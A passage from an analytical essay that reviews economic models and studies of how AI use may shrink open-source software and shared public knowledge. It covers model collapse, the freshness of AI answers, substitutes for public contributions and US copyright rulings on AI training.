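In their model, developers pay to build a project before they know how good it will be. They then decide whether to publish it, which requires documentation and upkeep. Publishing pays only if the package attracts enough users, because each user who deals with the project directly brings its developer some reward, such as reputation, a job offer or a paying customer. Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through AI. The share who choose AI is

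v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ is the productivity of AI-mediated use relative to direct use, and θ measures how readily people switch between the two. With θ = 3, half of users choose AI when the two are equally productive, and 70% do when AI is a third more productive.

AI then has two opposing effects. It makes every package easier to use, which also lowers the cost of building new packages from old ones. But the developer's reward falls in proportion to the share of users who still use the package directly, 1 − v. In the long run, each outcome relative to a world without AI equals 1 − v raised to some power. The powers depend on θ and three other numbers:

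- σ = 1.5 measures how easily users can replace one package with another.
- β = 1/3 is the weight of existing software, as opposed to human labour, in building new software.
- γ = 3 describes how unequal projects are in quality, with lower values meaning more outstanding projects.

With s = 1/σ − 1/θ and η = 1 − β/γ, an AI share of 70% gives these results:

| Outcome | Power of 1 − v | Value at v = 0.7 (without AI = 1) |
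|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 1 + βs/η = 1.125 | 0.26 |
| Packages published | 1 | 0.30 |
| Average quality | βs/(γη) = 0.042 | 0.95 |
| User welfare | s + βs/(γη) = 0.375 | 0.64 |

Welfare falls by 36% even though AI makes the average package 1.49 times as useful. Users have only 30% as many packages to choose from, so many no longer find one that suits their task, which multiplies welfare by 0.45. Lower package quality multiplies it by a further 0.95. Quality falls because the number of projects started shrinks slightly more than the number published, so publication becomes a little less selective.

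The loss of welfare depends on the assumption that θ exceeds σ, which means people switch between direct and AI-mediated use of a package more readily than between packages. They therefore give up direct use for a modest gain in convenience, but lose a lot when a package disappears. If θ equalled σ, the gain and the loss would cancel out.

Koren and colleagues derive θ from field experiments in which AI coding assistance raised productivity by 26% to 56%. These experiments tested much weaker tools than today's coding agents. At an AI share of 70%, users would break even if AI made the average package about 2.2 times as useful, rather than 1.49 times. That no longer seems far-fetched, but the required gain grows with the AI share, and at 90% AI would have to make packages 4.6 times as useful.

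### How much would AI users have to contribute?

Supply can rise at first. If developers use AI to write software while everyone else still uses packages directly, AI lowers development costs without reducing developers' rewards. At the same 70% share, Koren and colleagues' formulas then give 16% more projects and 5% higher quality, but the number of published packages doesn't rise because the extra projects compete for the same users. The boom in new GitHub repositories could be this early phase, so it doesn't refute the long-run prediction.

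The long-run loss also depends on how much AI users contribute to a developer's reward compared with direct users. Koren and colleagues calculate that AI users must contribute at least 84% as much as direct users to keep the number of new projects from falling. The threshold is high because AI lowers development costs by only about 12%, which can't make up for a large drop in rewards.

But the same formulas give a much lower threshold for keeping users as well off as before than for keeping up the number of projects.

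| Case, at a 70% AI share | Projects started | Packages published | Quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers use AI | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| AI users contribute nothing | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| AI users contribute 35% as much | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI users contribute 84% as much | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.44 |

At 35%, there are 45% fewer packages, but each is so much easier to use that users are no worse off. At 84%, users are 44% better off than before AI. So a shrinking supply of open-source software doesn't by itself show that society is losing. The 84% figure is a sensible target for someone who wants to preserve today's rate of new projects, but falling short of it doesn't show that AI does more harm than good.

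### Maintainers with other incomes

The claim in the paper's title depends on AI users contributing nothing and developers having no other reward. The blogger huizhou92, in *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, calls this premise shaky because it assumes that projects need contact with their users to survive. Many don't, since a company that pays an engineer to improve Linux won't stop because fewer people read the documentation. Koren and colleagues themselves cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' labour.

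They also cite a market-research estimate that large enterprises made up more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022. This figure is useful for a rough calculation, though it doesn't measure how maintainers earn their rewards. If 69% of the reward did not depend on how people use the software, and AI users contributed nothing to the rest, the model would give 14% fewer new projects but 31% higher welfare. Users would break even if only 35% of the reward were independent of how people use the software.

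However, an average may not show who loses. InfoQ (2026) reports that Koren expects popular libraries to keep finding sponsors while small, niche projects suffer. Linux began as one person's project, so sponsoring today's successful software may do little for its successors. Tailwind, which sold components to people reading its documentation, is much more like the business in the model than Linux is.

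The model also treats human labour as essential and holds its cost fixed. In it, AI makes existing packages easier to build on but doesn't take over the design and upkeep of new ones. If AI also cut the labour cost of a project to about a sixth, the formulas would give as many new projects as before and no loss of welfare, even if AI users contributed nothing. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that the share of changes to 5,682 widely used repositories with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are minimums, since many people don't declare their use of AI. The growth suggests that a fixed labour cost is becoming a less realistic assumption, though writing changes is only part of a maintainer's work.

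### Knowledge as a by-product

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider knowledge more broadly in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. A doctor can learn little from symptoms without understanding the disease.

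In their model, people acquire both kinds through the same effort. They make the effort mainly to solve their own problem, but it also adds a little to the stock of general knowledge that everyone shares. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, mostly wants a working program, though other people benefit from a public explanation. AI agents supply the context-specific part directly. In its simplest form, the model has three equations:

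Payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

Y = p + e + τ

1/X′ = 1/(X + N × e) + D

X is the precision of shared general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what a person knows about their own case. G converts precision into the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful. The payoff multiplies the two probabilities because a good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, then subtracts the cost of effort, e. The second equation adds what the person already knew (p), what they learn through effort, and the accuracy of the AI's advice (τ). In the third, X′ is the shared knowledge passed to the next generation. Everyone's effort adds to it through N, the number of people who pool what they learn, while D makes it less precise as the world changes.

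More shared knowledge makes effort more rewarding, because people can do more with an understanding of their own case. More accurate AI reduces that reward by giving them most of the context they need without the effort. Nobody takes into account that putting in less effort leaves less shared knowledge for others.

The next table shows the long-run solutions to the equations with p = 0.5, D = 1, N = 10 and α = 2. These values are illustrative, so only the pattern matters.

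| AI accuracy, τ | Effort compared with no AI | General part right | Context part right | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 61% | 60% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 39% | 55% | 79% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 8% | 43% | 94% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 27% | 99% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 14% | 99.9% | 0.14 |

Moderately accurate AI helps people, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off than no AI. When accuracy rises from 3 to 6, people get the context right 5 percentage points more often but the general part right 16 points less often. The gains shrink because people already get the context right almost every time, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. The harm is delayed because people still have the old general knowledge when the AI arrives. With an AI of accuracy 10, the payoff jumps to about 0.61 at first, then falls to 0.14.

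Better pooling has no such drawback in this model. It makes the same effort more informative for everyone, and the increase in shared knowledge gives people a reason to put in more effort. With an AI accuracy of 3, enlarging the pool from 10 people to 100 raises the success rate on the general part from 43% to 61% and the payoff from 0.41 to 0.58. This is an argument for public forums, open repositories and other ways of sharing what people learn. But the AI accuracy that a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in size raises that accuracy by the same amount.

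Pooling through AI itself helps less reliably. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. They find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. Pooling helps in the first model because it combines what people have learned separately. An AI that updates too quickly can instead return people's own opinions to them as if they were new evidence.

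### When does knowledge collapse?

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but never reaches zero at any finite level of accuracy. A collapse trap, in which it falls to zero and stays there, also requires effort to be very elastic. The elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, and in this model it equals 1/(α − 1). Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a collapse trap exists only if this elasticity exceeds 4.

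The number comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain the stock of shared knowledge, X. When X is small, the reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, and the effort needed is roughly proportional to X². If X falls to a quarter, the reward halves and the effort needed falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls to a quarter, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to 1/64, so the stock shrinks further and effort falls again.

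Above an elasticity of 4, a society can sustain its knowledge only if it starts with more than a tipping-point amount. More accurate AI raises that tipping point, until no starting stock is large enough. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider suspending AI advice until knowledge has recovered, then permanently capping the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer has a reason to make its product worse and that an international cap would be very hard to enforce. They prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling, which a country or a profession can adopt by itself.

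Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the elasticity, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's central gap. At an elasticity of 4, which is very high, a 10% lower reward would cut effort by about a third. The only evidence so far is indirect. When China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, contributors elsewhere cut their work by 43%. If their reward was proportional to their audience, an elasticity of 4 would mean they cut their work that much after losing only 13% of their readers. The block presumably removed many more readers, which suggests a lower elasticity. Doctors and engineers probably respond even less, because licensing and liability oblige them to keep learning.

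A low elasticity makes a trap unlikely, but very accurate AI can still lower the payoff, as it does in the table, where the elasticity is just 1. That result depends instead on the assumption that new general knowledge comes only as a by-product of the effort AI discourages.

### People and machines that add knowledge anyway

Hollis Robbins attacks this assumption in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply to the paper. Robbins points out that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real communities include older experts who teach, review and correct because they care about their reputation or the people who depend on them. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped raise children after they could no longer have their own. AI advice doesn't reduce these experts' effort, because they don't work for the private benefit that it replaces.

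AI can add general knowledge too. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose results any biologist can use. They say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge. They add that AI may help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a quick fix into proper documentation.

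Both objections amount to adding a steady flow of general knowledge that doesn't depend on ordinary users' effort. In the example, at an AI accuracy of 10, a flow equal to less than 3% of pre-AI contributions is enough to bring the payoff back to 0.34, the level without AI. A flow equal to half of those contributions raises it to 0.57. People then know less in general than they did before AI, but they get nearly perfect advice about their own case with almost no effort.

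Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension. They prove that a steady flow of it prevents shared knowledge from collapsing completely, but that shared knowledge still declines as AI advice becomes more accurate. This result covers knowledge and effort but not welfare, and in the illustration welfare can be much higher than before AI even when knowledge is lower. They also hold the flow fixed as the advice improves, although a more capable AI would probably discover more. In another extension, AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, and their warning holds only if pooling improves slowly enough.

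These replies weaken the prediction of collapse more than the concern about the commons. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, conclude from existing research that handing mental work to AI can make it harder for people to learn skills, depending on how they use it. If fewer novices become experts, the flow that Robbins relies on could dry up a generation later. An AI's discovery also adds to the shared stock only if somebody publishes it rather than leaving it in a provider's logs.

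The economist Thiemo Fetzer thinks the model is too optimistic. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* argues that markets reward the substitution, because companies can easily sell context-specific predictions but earn little from checking and explaining general knowledge. This fits the difference between AI companies' revenue and what writers of open text receive, but Fetzer doesn't estimate how much this incentive increases the risk.

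### Losses that stop by themselves

In some models, the decline limits itself. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, draws on Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about people who can either make the effort to find something out or copy others without effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes effort worth 0.2. Someone who finds out gains 0.8, so copying is better as long as copied answers are right more than 80% of the time. But as more people copy, fewer keep up with a changing world and the copied answers become outdated. Copying stops spreading when its accuracy falls to 80%, and everyone then gains 0.8, the same as if nobody had copied.

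Applied to AI, this means that some people keep learning for themselves because the AI's mistakes make it worthwhile. Knowledge doesn't collapse, but the convenience of asking an AI brings no lasting benefit. People can escape the paradox if they check the AI's answer and, when it is wrong, work out the answer themselves. The economic model in *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) also limits the decline, because worse data makes AI less productive and some of the workers it displaced return.

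Rogers and Acemoglu reach different conclusions because they disagree about how scarce knowledge affects the rewards of learning. In Rogers' account, people gain more from finding things out themselves when knowledge is scarce, since copied answers are less reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues expect people to gain less, since they lack the general understanding to use what they learn. Each account could be right in some fields. A programmer with a wrong answer can often test a fix without much theory, while a medical student without good textbooks may struggle to learn anything from a patient.

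A loss can also persist without collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models people who work in pairs and share the results equally. In one example, human work produces a result worth 4.5 and takes effort worth 2. AI work takes effort worth 1.5, but its result is worth less as more people use AI, because developers retrain the AI on its own output. People keep switching to AI until its result is worth only 3.5. At that point, someone who uses AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from their share of the result, so they have no reason to switch back. But their partner also loses 0.5. The average payoff ends at 2.25, compared with 2.5 before AI.

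For tasks that nobody would have done unaided, the same model predicts only gains, because even mediocre AI work is better than none. For other tasks, AI can lower welfare in the model only because it gets worse as its use spreads.

### What to measure

Existing data on open-source software don't yet show whether Koren and colleagues or their critics are right. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that the 1,500 most downloaded Python packages had a median of five or six releases a year from 2018 to 2025. This shows neither a boom nor a collapse, but data on established packages reveal little about whether people are starting new ones. According to a press article quoted in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, Koren's team tested six coding models and found that the packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.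 If so, the link between how much a package is used and how much its maintainers are rewarded is weakening, though the effect on the supply of packages is not yet known.

Different measurements would test the main assumptions.

| What to measure | Result that would support the warning | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' income and recognition, by source | AI users bring far less than 35% of what direct users bring, and other income is small | Most rewards don't depend on visits |
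| New packages that other projects come to rely on | They decline most where AI has replaced direct use | They hold up despite fewer visits |
| Contributors' response to a change in their reward | Effort falls more than four times as fast as the reward | Effort hardly changes |
| New general knowledge from AI and committed experts | It is scarce, or stays private | It reaches the public record in useful amounts |

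Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating how effort responds to AI by comparing teams or companies that get AI tools at different times. Researchers would count public contributions and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop. They would also need data from private channels, because in public data a discussion that moves from a forum to a company chat looks the same as one that never happened. However, the threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward, so testing it requires changes in the reward itself, such as a larger audience or more thanks for some contributors than for others.

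Contributors may also react to how companies use their work. *Good Question!* (2026) cites research on Unsplash, a site for free photographs, where contributors uploaded less and left more often after their pictures became part of an AI training dataset. None of the models above includes such a reaction. If it is common, contributions could fall even where AI does not reduce visits.

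## Can AI developers do without new open knowledge?

AI models depend on both the stock of text that people have already published and the flow of new facts, software versions and events. Developers keep the stock when contributors leave, and they can filter it better, train larger models on it and add reinforcement learning. Models can therefore improve at mathematics or programming for years without new forum posts. They kept improving through 2026 while people almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, and Vincent and Pham worry that people will conclude that the commons no longer matters to AI.

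Most benchmarks would not reveal a shortage of new facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, explains that its factual benchmarks cover only facts that don't change. Suppose 5% of the facts that users ask about change each year. A model that answered every question about them correctly today, but was never trained on new facts, would answer only about 77% correctly after five years and still score perfectly on the unchanging facts.

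### Last month's news

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests models with questions about news from November and December 2025, after their training data ended. Without internet access, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered 21.5% of 200 questions correctly, some by sensible guessing. With OpenAI's own web search, it answered 90% correctly.

*Retrieved but Not Read*, by Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), found a similar gap. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, got 23% of open questions right without search and 93.5% with it, not counting the questions it declined to answer.

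Search therefore makes up for most of what a model missed in training, but only if somebody has published the answer. Most of the facts in Walters and colleagues' test came from Wikipedia, Wikidata and government records. Zhang and colleagues chose their events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and took the details from news articles. A model that searches the web still depends on open knowledge, but when it answers instead of when it is trained. It may also depend more on each source. Removing one website from the training data often does little harm because other sites repeat the same facts, whereas a new fact may at first appear on only one page.

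In one experiment, Walters and colleagues ensured that the search results always included a page with the current answer. Even then, Google's Gemma 4 accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, but none when the researchers put the same Wikipedia page in its prompt. So the models do well when a volunteer has updated the page and they read it. Neither study measured what happens when nobody has updated it, but one of Luna's mistakes suggests that models would probably rely on outdated sources. Five months after a new chief executive took over at PayPal, Luna confirmed that the previous one still had the job, and cited an old article on PayPal's own website.

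There is less evidence about events that few people write about. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, searched for 1,901 of the most and least reported events in nine countries. For local users, 41.3% of the news that search engines returned was domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for AI models. The study compared sources and did not measure the accuracy of answers. But if AI search makes local outlets less visible, it could weaken the publishers most likely to report events that get little coverage.

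### New software

Software offers a harder test, because a model has to use new information correctly as well as find it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 recent changes to Python libraries (collections of ready-made code). When the models received only a short description of each change, 43% of the programs that used the new feature ran. With full documentation, 66% did. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarises earlier benchmarks in which models were also less accurate on recent releases that their training data barely covered. But these studies used models such as GPT-4o mini and Code Llama, which are far behind today's coding agents, and the models in Ashik and colleagues' study couldn't run their programs and fix the errors.

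Current agents cope much better. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote new libraries that nobody had discussed in public, and other agents then used them without internet access. The resulting programs passed 84% to 87% of their tests, about the same as programs written with established libraries or with none. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the agents had mastered the new libraries, because they could solve every task without one and often rewrote functions that the library already provided.

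*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on four obscure languages, including Brainfuck, in which even simple programs are long strings of punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of 320 problems, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The strongest agents wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, then ran that code and corrected their mistakes. When the researchers forbade this method, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79. The agents could learn an unfamiliar language by experiment, but they relied heavily on Python, which people have documented in great detail.

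Weaker agents gained more from other people's work. Written advice about the Python method raised the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's Brainfuck score only from 5 to 8, but a small library of helper code raised it to 53. A developer with a weaker model may therefore need shared code more than the leading developer does.

Agents also seem to learn more from a program's code than from its documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) includes 100 questions designed to require documentation. Even on these, access to the code raised scores by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and documentation added only another 0.07. According to *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), documentation helps only when it explains something the code doesn't show. In one example, a program applied access rules in the order they were listed, and reading or running the code couldn't reveal that its author had meant the most important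 rule to come first.

These results suggest that AI developers can replace most of the help programmers used to give one another on Stack Overflow, but can't as easily replace the people who write new software and explain what it is meant to do. The questions people still post on Stack Overflow may also be hard to replace, since more of them now concern the rarely discussed subjects that Han and colleagues identified.

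### Does AI-written text ruin later models?

A common warning is that AI text will fill the web and spoil the data for later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline in models "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the simplest case, the first model learns from human text, and each later model learns only from text written by the one before it. Errors build up because each sample of text is finite, a model can't represent every pattern, and training is imperfect. Rare material disappears first. Later models produce a narrow range of text that bears little resemblance to the original.

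The first of these errors alone can cause the loss of rare material. Suppose one sentence in a million contains a certain fact, and each model writes a million sentences to train the next. Even if the first model learns exactly how often each fact appears, there is a 37% chance that none of its sentences will contain this one, and then no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, about 84% of such facts are lost, while a fact found in one of every thousand sentences is almost certain to survive.

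Shumailov and colleagues trained a small Meta model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers included 10% of the original text in each round of training, performance declined only slightly.

In practice, nobody deletes the old text after training a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing the original data and adding to it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added it to all the earlier data.

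They also proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. The next table shows the error relative to that of the first model, which learned only from real data.

| Rounds of training | AI data replaces the old data | Only AI data, but more each round | AI data added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | at most 1.63 |

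With replacement, every round adds a full unit of squared error. If developers keep everything, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, so they add at most 1/i² units:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, no matter how many rounds follow. The middle column shows that a growing amount of data isn't enough by itself. Without the original data, the error keeps rising, though slowly.

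*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse can persist even when developers mix real and synthetic data. This is compatible with the finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers use different tests. The experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* kept the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaced a real one, and compared the result with training on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked only whether the error grows without limit, and it can remain stable even when a mixture gives worse results than human data alone.

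In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 earlier papers. They concluded that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions, because developers keep old data and filter new data, but that models will lose some rare material. More recent papers examine how much fresh human data is enough. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data, above which models remain stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that a small fixed share of real data can be too little, so the 10% in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment isn't a general rule.

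Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained coding models on their own programs, which a computer can check more easily than prose. Every version still ended up worse than it had started. Filtering out programs that failed automatic checks sometimes slowed the decline. When a model judged its own programs, it rated them more favorably as they got worse. However, the models were small and received no new human code. A program can also compile and still give the wrong answer, so tests of whether it does its job would be a better filter.

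All these experiments measure how well models reproduce data from a world that doesn't change. Keeping the old text can prevent collapse, but that text doesn't include new facts, such as who won yesterday's election. If developers let the commons decline, their models are much more likely to become out of date than to collapse.

### Substitutes for public contributions

Developers have at least five ways to make up for missing contributions, but each still draws on open sources.

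| Substitute | What it can replace | What it still needs from open sources |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | More and clearer text about known facts | Text to rephrase, and the earlier training of the model that does it |
| Reinforcement learning | Worked solutions to checkable problems | Problems, software and tests to practise on |
| Paid experts | Explanations and judgements that few people publish | The references that experts consult |
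| Interaction data | Public questions, failed attempts and fixes | The software and documents that users work with |
| Live retrieval | Frequent retraining on new facts | Pages that somebody keeps up to date |

Synthetic data lets developers get more out of existing text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to predict text as well as models trained on ordinary pages alone. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a similar gain, with training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. But in Kang and colleagues' tests, models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on the originals,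 and models trained only on AI-written textbooks did worse. The textbooks also relied on web data, because they were generated from keywords taken from Common Crawl.

Hiring experts to replace a forum would be affordable. Programmers asked about 1.34 million questions on Stack Overflow in 2022. Paying $100 for each equivalent question and answer would cost a company $134 million a year, or less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Choosing the questions would be harder, because somebody would have to tell the experts what to write about, while Stack Overflow's questions came from people stuck on real problems.

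Interaction data can fill this gap, because a provider sees where its users get stuck. Vincent and Pham point out that most visitors to Stack Overflow only read it, while almost every user of a coding agent produces useful data. But these records can contain unnoticed mistakes. If an agent gives a plausible wrong answer and the user accepts it, the log may record a success. On a public forum, another reader could have objected.

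### What AI gives back

AI can also produce open knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, supervised by one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the work took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

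Both projects built on mathematics that people had already published and improved on it by making every step checkable. Such proofs suit the commons unusually well because a computer checks them, so they take much less of reviewers' time than AI-written encyclopaedia articles do. To be full public goods, however, the proofs need to be available as complete files, not just announced, under a licence that lets other mathematicians build on them.

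AI-written software could add to the commons too. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote libraries for about $15 each, and other agents used them about as well as they used established human-written ones. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the AI designers reproduced the main ideas of the established library, so they also drew on earlier open work. At that price, a company may prefer to generate a private library rather than publish one or help maintain an existing one. If 1,000 companies did so, they would spend $15,000 in total, but each would have to find and fix the same bugs separately.

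AI-made knowledge would invalidate the warning from Acemoglu and colleagues only if it could perfectly replace the knowledge people produce. Mathematics may come close, because AI can create and check proofs entirely on a computer. Knowledge of local politics does not, because someone has to attend council meetings to gather it.

### Would a decline hurt the developers?

Developers have a commercial reason to want up-to-date encyclopaedias, news and open-source software, because their products would give worse answers without them. They have much less reason to want public forums, since their own users now supply similar material. Developers face the same free-rider problem as readers, even for the resources they want. Suppose it costs 100 a year to keep an archive current, and the archive is worth 40 a year to each of five developers. Together they gain 200, but none of them would pay 100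 alone.

A leading developer might benefit from a decline in new open knowledge. If the archive goes out of date, rivals without many users lose the full 40, while the leader may lose only 10 because its logs contain much of the same information. Some of the rivals' customers may then switch to the leader. Shumailov and colleagues describe a related "first mover advantage" for companies that collected human text before AI output spread across the web, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have such collections. The leader's advantage is limited because a log of users' questions can't replace a missing news report, and rivals can learn from the leader's answers through distillation.

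Developers can also pay for new information selectively. They have good reason to buy financial news or hire programmers, because customers pay for accurate answers about finance and programming. They have much less reason to replace a volunteer who updates articles about a small town or writes in a language with few paying users. If that volunteer stops, the developer's revenue may hardly change, but people who depend on those articles may have no other source.

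## Can open knowledge be fenced, and who is shut out?

Because developers need fresh facts, the people who publish them could ask for something in return, but only if they can turn away developers who decline. Copyright, contracts and software each give publishers some power to do so. Publishers can't recall text already released under an open licence, since anyone with a copy of Wikipedia, for example, may pass it on. They can restrict only new text, access to a particular server, or a particular use of the text, such as reproducing it without credit.

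### What American courts have decided

American law lets a developer copy a work without permission if the copying is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the work's market. The AI cases depend mostly on whether training is "transformative", meaning it uses the work for a new purpose, and whether the product competes with the original.

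| Case | What the developer copied | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (district court, June 2025) | Books it had bought and scanned, and millions more from pirate websites | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta (district court, June 2025) | Books from pirate websites | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market |
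| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (appeals court, September 2026) | Summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw | Not fair use |

The Bartz ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, though Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes several appeals. The money compensates for how Anthropic obtained the books. Under the ruling, a developer with lawful copies would owe nothing for training, and anyone can lawfully download Wikipedia. The settlement also covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright with the US government, which Wikipedia editors and forum users rarely do.

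In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works without copying any of them. The 13 authors who sued lost because they offered hardly any evidence of this "market dilution". Open archives suffer a similar harm when their readers turn to AI answers instead, but contributors would struggle to argue this in court because they give their text away and so lose no sales. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls dilution a speculative collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address. Sag's point favours AI developers, but it also explains why copyright is an awkward tool for protecting a commons, since many of the people who would lose are future readers who own no copyright.

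Ross's search engine showed its users only passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy because they have no copyright. But to train it to recognise which passages answered a legal question, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise the points of law in each case. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that their use by Ross, which intended to compete directly with Westlaw, was not fair use.

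Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' reading of it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The ruling is a poor guide to how the larger cases in New York will end, because Ross's tool only retrieved existing text and the decision doesn't bind courts there. But it shows how a private company can gain control over the use of public documents by writing the best guide to them and stopping a competitor from training on that guide.

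### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing the case with about a dozen similar ones, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that the companies copied its work to build commercial substitutes, and that the plaintiffs in Bartz and Kadrey had not shown such competition. OpenAI relies on those two rulings and on the principle that nobody owns facts. The Trump administration has filed a brief supporting OpenAI, which Reuters' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (2026) describes as apparently the government's first intervention in the AI training cases.

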